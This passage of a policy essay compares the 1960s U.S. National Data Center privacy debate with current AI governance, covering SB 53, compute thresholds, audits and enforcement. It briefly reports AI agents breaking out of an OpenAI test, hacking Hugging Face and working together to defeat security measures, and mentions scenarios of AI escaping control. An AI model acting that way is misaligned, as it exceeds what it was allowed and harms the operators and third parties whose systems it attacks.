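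Insiders have misused their access to records at the IRS, the source of most of the tapes on Edgar Dunn's list. In the 1990s auditors caught employees reading the tax returns of neighbors and celebrities, and Congress made this a crime in 1997. Later a contractor, Charles Littlejohn, gave news organizations the tax records of President Trump and thousands of wealthy people. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. Littlejohn's job gave him access, so a password or an encrypted line would not have stopped him.

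### The census in the 1940s

The center's proponents relied heavily on the Census Bureau's record. Dunn called the legal protections for federal statistics "phenomenally successful" in an article that Kraus quotes, and Herman Miller wrote that there had been no scandals. Miller was right, but only because the public did not know what the bureau had done during the Second World War.

In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. According to Anderson and Seltzer, it set aside the confidentiality of the census and let the Commerce Secretary hand over individual records. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act.

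Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau gave officials block-by-block figures that helped them find Japanese American neighborhoods in seven states, from which the government was sending people to internment camps. On August 4, 1943, the Treasury Secretary asked on behalf of the Secret Service for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau released the information seven days later. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, allegedly made 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

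This was legal at the time. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the bureau had released names in other parts of the country, though they suspect from the quick reply that such requests were routine. They also found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, about other people. The bureau had no record of any of this, and they found the memos in Commerce Department files. Until they published their findings in 2007, the bureau maintained it had never given out names. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director who had apologized in 2000 for the neighborhood figures, called the new evidence convincing.

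The episode weakens Dunn's claim that a statistical system would tempt few officials, at least in wartime. It also shows that safeguards can be removed without the takeover by evil men that Canon Hamilton warned about. In 1942 an elected Congress suspended the bureau's safeguards by an ordinary law that the bureau supported. A data center under the same kind of statute could have lost its protection just as quickly, and it would also have held incomes and work histories.

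Congress restored the protection in 1947, and no similar disclosure has become known in the nearly 80 years since. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wartime disclosure of names took more than 60 years to become public.

### Forgetting and conforming

Gallagher's claim that the computer "neither forgives nor forgets" is only half true. Federal agencies in the 1960s often lost the use of their own tapes because they had not documented them, and data stay readable only when someone pays to maintain them. As storage became cheaper, keeping a file became easier than deciding what to delete. OPM told anyone whose background it had investigated since 2000 that the theft had very likely included their records, and the stolen files might also have included people investigated earlier.

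Laws can still limit how long systems keep or report old records. Credit bureaus must leave most bad debts out of their reports after seven years, and the National Directory of New Hires deletes entries after two. Neither rule helps much when the original record was wrong. Carr reports that some of the people Michigan accused were still failing credit checks in 2024.

Arthur Miller's prediction that people would avoid lawful politics is harder to test. In 1968 the House committee on government operations similarly warned that freedom could not long survive "a suffocating sense of surveillance" (quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*). Researchers have since compared people's behavior before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on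 terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth or more. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, of a few percent, in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

These studies support a milder version of Miller's forecast, since reading about terrorism is lawful but isn't political activity. Protest seems to have been less sensitive to surveillance. In April 1971, weeks after former agents told Senator Ervin's subcommittee about the Army's files, several hundred thousand people marched in Washington against the Vietnam War. Others may have stayed home for fear of surveillance, but there is no way to count them.

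### Companies that sell, and agencies that buy

The largest gap in the forecasts concerns companies. Vance Packard and Kenneth Karst had described a trade in files, and Armer saw that a payment network would record where people were. But hardly anyone foresaw that most people would carry a device that reports their location all day, or that the government would buy the data.

Much of this business goes through data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with. A weather app, for example, might record a phone's coordinates along with an advertising number. A broker buys such records from many apps and combines them, and an agency pays to search the combined data. The records don't include names, but the addresses where a phone is kept at night and during the workday are usually enough to identify its owner.

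In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to get 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. Agencies hold that the ruling does not apply to data sold on the open market. The FBI told the Senate in 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The Privacy Act offers little protection because it covers an agency's own systems of records, and an agency can search a broker's database without creating such a system.

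Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, describes a declassified report which found that the intelligence agencies knew neither how much commercial data they had nor what they were doing with it. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data which seem harmless one piece at a time can raise serious privacy concerns in combination. This is the old worry about linking records, applied to records that the agencies did not collect themselves. ODNI published its first report on the agencies' purchases of commercial data in September 2026, but federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable, as Sherman (2026) complains in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*.

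Phone companies face stricter rules than most app makers and data brokers. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the Federal Communications Commission, which had sought to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

*The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* argues that the center's defeat was a pyrrhic victory, because fear of the state led legislators to overlook private collection and companies filled the gap. The claim about legislators is mostly fair, although Congress did regulate credit bureaus in 1970 and HEW's committee wanted one code for government and business. The claim that companies filled a gap left by the center is less convincing, because the center would have held tax, Social Security and survey records, and a federal archive of those would not have stopped anyone from selling phone locations.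 Congress's decision in 1974 to leave businesses out of the Privacy Act probably mattered more than the center's defeat.

### What the Nordic countries built

Nordic governments did much of what Americans rejected. Sweden began giving every resident a personal identification number in 1947. Denmark opened a central computerized population register in 1968, the same year the Budget Bureau put off the center. By 1981 Denmark could take a census entirely from its registers. Its statistics office links records on income, work, schooling and health for the whole population. Approved researchers can analyze these records, with codes replacing the personal numbers, but can take away only their results. This arrangement is close to what Carl Kaysen's task force wanted.

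Research did benefit from these registers. In 2002 Danish researchers used them to test whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. They followed all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 through 1998 and found no higher risk among those vaccinated. Only 316 of the children were diagnosed with autistic disorder. A 1-in-1,000 sample, like the Census Bureau's from 1960, would have included about 540 of the children and probably none of the 316.

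American researchers eventually got some of the same benefits without a center. Kraus reports that the Census Bureau saved nearly $70 million in 1982 by using other agencies' records instead of mailing four million forms to small businesses. In 2018 Raj Chetty and colleagues published estimates of how children from each neighborhood fared as adults, based on linked tax and census records for 20 million people. Planners of the 1960s social programs had wanted this kind of result about fifty years earlier.

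The Nordic registers have had failures too. In 1986 Swedes learned from the press that sociologists had been linking records on about 15,000 people from Stockholm for two decades, mostly without their knowledge. Nobody had leaked anything, but the outcry was so strong that the project removed the identities from its files. In 2015 a Danish health institute mailed two unencrypted discs with health data on more than five million people, and the post office delivered them to a Chinese visa office by mistake. In 2013 a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden had themselves compiled a file of more than 4,000 Roma, many of them children, arranged by family, as the U.S. Army had compiled its own files on protesters.

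No Nordic statistics office is known to have become a supplier of dossiers, which is moderate evidence against Gallagher's central prediction. But the Nordic countries are small and have had stable, trusted governments throughout the period. The Netherlands also kept excellent population registers before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and the registers were only one reason the death rate was so high. Still, experience from stable periods alone will understate the risk of central files.

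### Vague, self-defeating and lucky forecasts

A forecast without a date can come true at any time, but it can't be proved wrong. Suppose some kind of abuse has a 3% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within ten years is 26%, and within sixty years it is 84%. An undated prediction made in 1966 would probably have come true by now, even though the abuse was unlikely in any given year. Vague wording can make a forecast just as hard to check. Eugene Levin warned of "chaos" by 1980 but didn't define chaos.

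A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. The center never turned into a store of dossiers, partly because Gallagher said it would, so that outcome doesn't show he was wrong. One way to check whether warnings mattered is to compare cases where officials acted on them with cases where they didn't. After Congress limited how long credit bureaus could report old debts, the bureaus dropped them. HEW's committee asked for limits on the use of the Social Security number, but Congress passed weak ones and its use kept spreading. Congress mostly didn't regulate other companies' files, and a large trade in them followed. This pattern suggests that the warnings made a difference where they led to rules, but the evidence is weak because Congress probably regulated where it was easiest.

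Praising forecasts in hindsight is misleading in a different way, because people remember the lines that fit. In 1966 Representative Horton feared that computers would choose "even the girl we marry". By 2017 about 39% of new heterosexual couples in the United States were meeting online, often through sites that used software to suggest partners. Horton could generously be said to have foreseen dating apps, but he feared that a machine would make the decision, and people still make it themselves.

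*The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls a 1967 speech by Gallagher strikingly accurate. But the speech's warning that a computer with an "insatiable appetite for information" may become the heart of a surveillance system nearly matches a passage in Arthur Miller's article in *The Atlantic* that year. The same history also cites Miller's testimony of that March for the passage. Crediting both men with the warning would count one forecast twice.

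Senator Long warned planners not to ignore "individual, private interests" when he opened a hearing on computers and privacy. He most likely meant the interests of private citizens, but the same history credits him with foreseeing the power of private companies.

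## What the record suggests for governing AI in advance

Anticipatory governance means making rules or institutions for a technology before anyone knows its main effects. Gallagher's hearings were an improvised version, since his subcommittee was looking for the dangers of a facility that did not exist. Scholars who took up the phrase in the 2000s, such as David Guston of Arizona State University, meant something more organized, with regular foresight work, public consultation, and social scientists working alongside engineers who can still change their designs.

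*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) described the main difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Social Security number shows the later stage, since by 1974 too many computer systems relied on it for Congress to restrict it much. The National Data Center debate shows the earlier stage, when Gallagher fought a single large federal file, but much of the harm came from agencies that exchanged tapes and companies that sold data.

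Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, and he advised governments to prefer choices they could easily reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $1 million to impose now and $10 million once organizations have built their systems without it, and there is a 50% chance that the country will need it. Waiting costs $5 million on average. Acting now costs $1 million, but an early rule may miss the real problem, and the country would then still have to pay the $10 million later. If the early rule has a 30% chance of fitting the problem, acting now costs an average of 1 + (50% × 70% × 10) = $4.5 million, slightly less than waiting. If the chance is only 10%, acting now costs $5.5 million on average, more than waiting. Early rules therefore make the most sense when they would help against several possible harms, including ones nobody has thought of.

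*Trust but Verify* (GovAI, 2026; first published by the Carnegie Endowment) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Rules made too soon may entrench policies that don't work, and delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report is about California's SB 53, which has applied to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, since January 2026. The law mostly lets these companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose what they do, so that legislators will have better evidence when they write the next law.

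### Stopping one project

When the Budget Bureau dropped the center, critics had blocked a building and its budget, but any two agencies with tapes could still match their records. By 1977 HEW was checking federal employees against the welfare rolls. Similarly, Congress closed Poindexter's office in 2003, but parts of its program moved to the National Security Agency.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He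 welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

According to Kaplan's data in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Limiting only pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring safety risks of its own. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the research AI is doing.

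Stopping a project can still be worthwhile. The center's defeat gave Congress several years to learn the subject, and no agency is known to have a single file on everyone. Stopping may also work better for AI than it did for records. An ordinary computer could match two tapes of records, but training the strongest AI models takes huge data centers that few companies can afford. How long a halt would delay such models depends on how quickly other developers learn to train them with less computing power.

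### Whom a law covers

Each privacy law of the 1970s covered the organizations that worried legislators when they wrote it. The Privacy Act did not cover businesses, and data brokers later collected information that federal agencies were not supposed to collect.

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. To satisfy the bill's opponents, legislators raised the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below a threshold of computing power, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

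The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although a U.S. government center had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Congress left a similar gap in 1974, when it regulated the IRS but not the companies that sold mailing lists.

The argument for a narrow law is that it can pass. Senator Ervin's first bill covered every organization that kept personal files, and even Alan Westin thought that impractical. A narrow law may also be easier to enforce, since a state attorney general can watch a handful of companies but probably not every business that uses AI. The narrow laws of the 1970s helped the people they covered. But Congress never passed laws for the companies it had left for later study, except in a few industries such as banking.

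### Definitions that age

The Privacy Act's definition of a "system of records" suited paper files but worked poorly for searchable computers. The Privacy Protection Study Commission asked for a change in 1977, but Congress kept the definition.

AI laws have a similar definition. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. In October 2025 analysts thought that only a few models had passed this threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment expected other major companies to pass it soon. Fourteen months later Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that set new performance records. A company is still covered by the law if any one of its models is above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not apply to models below it, however capable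 they are.

Better training methods explain most of this. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. Lowering the law's threshold tenfold would then restore its original coverage for about two years.

A lower threshold has drawbacks too. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His worry about small companies is reasonable, but by Kaplan's figures, published four days later, the proposed threshold was less than ten times below most of the 2026 Claude models.

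California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds still make sense. But legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, so the legislature itself will have to act on the department's advice. Congress did not act on similar advice in 1977.

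A large advantage of computing thresholds is that a company can work out in advance whether it will cross one. If the law instead covered any model with dangerous abilities, companies and regulators would have to test for those abilities and could disagree about the results. Updating the threshold often is probably better than abandoning it.

A law's definition of harm can also leave out incidents that matter. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brandon Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider this serious enough for SB 53's reporting rule. The law mainly counts incidents that kill or injure someone or that greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Its drafters, like the critics of the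 center, had imagined a very large harm, but a smaller one came first.

### Notices, and who can enforce them

The Privacy Act's duty to publish a notice of each record system has held up much better than the Act's definitions. The duty did not depend on a forecast, so it applied to the expanded SAVE as easily as to a room of tapes. Judge Sooknanan could rule against the Department of Homeland Security partly because the department published its notice five months after the system opened.

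The new state laws rely heavily on such duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three center on openness, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the National Law Review, California requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state's emergency office a risk assessment, normally every three months. The state also requires all frontier developers to publish a report on their models and to report safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

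A published notice does little by itself. Few people read the *Federal Register*, and the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling three months after she made it. The SAVE case also needed someone to sue, and the League of Women Voters could do so because federal law lets people challenge agencies in court. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the publication rules, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts at up to $1 million per violation. If a future attorney general has no interest in the subject, companies will face no penalties for breaking those rules.

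### The missing regulator

Congress removed the permanent commission from the Privacy Act, and oversight of the government was left to bodies within it. The Office of Management and Budget never disapproved a computer match. GAO found in 1993 that the agencies' review boards had not rejected one either.

Illinois has gone furthest toward outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Maggie Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Julia Edinger, 2026) explains that it adds a requirement for independent auditors to review large developers' safety practices every year. The audits start in 2028. Annual independent audits are an improvement on a review board of the agency's own officials, but an auditor,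 unlike a regulator, has no power to stop a problem it reports.

California is moving the same way. In September 2026 it passed laws on organizations that verify AI safety and on the independence of AI auditors. In November, state officials recommended that California set the safety standards itself and require independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The officials also want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown, and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January.

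A regulator can also fail. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a study of international bodies, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue that a central institution may be easier for companies to lobby because they have only one body to influence, hard to change once it exists, and slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. They think a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork, and suggest protections such as regular renegotiation and rules that expire unless renewed. Sweden's experience is another reason for modest expectations, since the country had a data inspection board for 13 years before the press exposed the Stockholm sociologists' record linking in 1986.

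The privacy record is good evidence that self-supervision fails, but weaker evidence that an outside supervisor would have succeeded, since the United States never tried one for federal files.

### Studying the systems first

Westin and Baker finished their study two years before Congress passed the Privacy Act, early enough for legislators to use their findings. Their grant would be worth well over a million dollars today, but the study showed that this kind of fieldwork was feasible and cheap compared with the systems being examined.

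Something similar has begun at AI companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals and list what was missing. Westin and Baker also depended on organizations that chose to let them in, but their readers had no such list.

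Anthropic has also published three measures: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company with about the same access as its risk staff. This is more than the Army offered in 1971. But like the Army's rules, it is a policy that the organization wrote and can change, so a legal right of access would last longer.

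The bigger problem is that AI changes too quickly for a long study. Westin and Baker took three years, and their findings held because record-keeping changed slowly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A three-year study of AI companies would mostly describe models no longer in use. Repeated short studies would suit AI better, even if each one is less thorough.

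### When votes arrive

Hundreds of privacy bills had produced only two major laws by 1972. Three months after Nixon resigned, the House passed its version of the Privacy Act almost unanimously.

California's recent history looks similar. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that alarm over rogue AI incidents led him to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat security measures.

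Reformers should not simply wait for a scandal. SB 53 became law before the first rogue AI hacks, so a legislature can pass a modest bill without one. Scandals also don't always produce good laws, or any laws. The main remedy after the OPM breach was credit monitoring. When a scandal does lead to a law, it affects what the law covers. Watergate was about abuse of government power, which made it easier to leave companies out. Preparation seems to matter most. In 1974 Congress had the HEW committee's principles and Ervin's bill to work from, and in 2026 Newsom had the text of SB 1047.

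### What early alarm cost

Some economists would draw the opposite lesson from the National Data Center, that Congress's fear of a useful project held back research for decades. They could cite the fact that Raj Chetty and his colleagues did not publish their neighborhood estimates until 2018, and that the National Secure Data Service is still a trial.

Any comparison of acting early with waiting should include this loss. In the example above, the loss from a rule with a 30% chance of fitting the problem was 4.5 units, against 5 for waiting. If the rule also blocked research worth 1 unit, the loss would rise to 5.5, and waiting would be better. Research that never took place is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people it would have helped.

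Officials and statisticians never united behind the center, so the alarm was not the only cause of the loss. The critics also had a middle option between the full center and nothing. Kaysen's task force wanted Congress to write the protections, and a strict law with a modest facility might have satisfied many people on both sides. A similar compromise for AI would restrict the most dangerous uses and make it easier for outside researchers to work on the rest.

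### How far the comparison goes

AI policy researchers already argue about historical comparisons, mostly with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere, hard to detect, and largely controlled by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, warn against failed approaches, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

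The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Some researchers conclude that rival countries will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage, a conclusion that does not depend on AI being much like a bomb.

The center is a useful warning in the same way, and in some respects a closer match, because both cases involve computers with many civilian uses. But the differences are large. The organizations people feared in 1966 were mostly public agencies with known addresses, budgets and legal duties, and Ervin could write to them, though some took years to answer. The leading AI developers are private companies with trade secrets. AI also changes faster than federal record-keeping did.

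The most important difference is that AI systems can act, whereas a tape of tax returns could not copy itself to another agency. Every safeguard in HEW's code assumes that a person decides to collect, use or disclose a record, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face took steps nobody had asked for. Paul Baran's advice to monitor unusual requests would help more against such actions than rules about notice and consent, which offer little protection.

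How much these differences matter depends partly on how AI will develop, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI will spread through existing institutions over decades, as electricity did, though they add that normal does not mean predictable. If they are right, most harm will come from agencies and companies that use AI carelessly, as Michigan used MiDAS, and the history of data banks is a good guide. In the opposing scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems improve themselves quickly and escape control. If that happens, the history will help much less.

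A single case also cannot show which causes mattered. The Privacy Act of 1974 followed both a good report and a scandal, and we cannot know whether either alone would have led to it. People remember the center partly because some of its critics' warnings look wise now. Historians write less about early warnings that came to nothing, so any collection of famous cases will make early warnings look more reliable than they are.

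The comparison is most likely to mislead on timing. The 1960s forecasts that gave dates were too early. Westin's four master files did not exist by 1975, and Armer's payment network arrived late. Forecasts of AI have erred the other way. Todd scored 18 months of them in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

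A legislator who concluded from the 1960s that computers arrive later than people warn would have been badly wrong about AI. But Todd's list mostly covers what AI can do and how much money it makes. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Westin and Baker reported something similar in 1972. The 55 organizations they studied had computers, but most of the feared changes had not yet followed.
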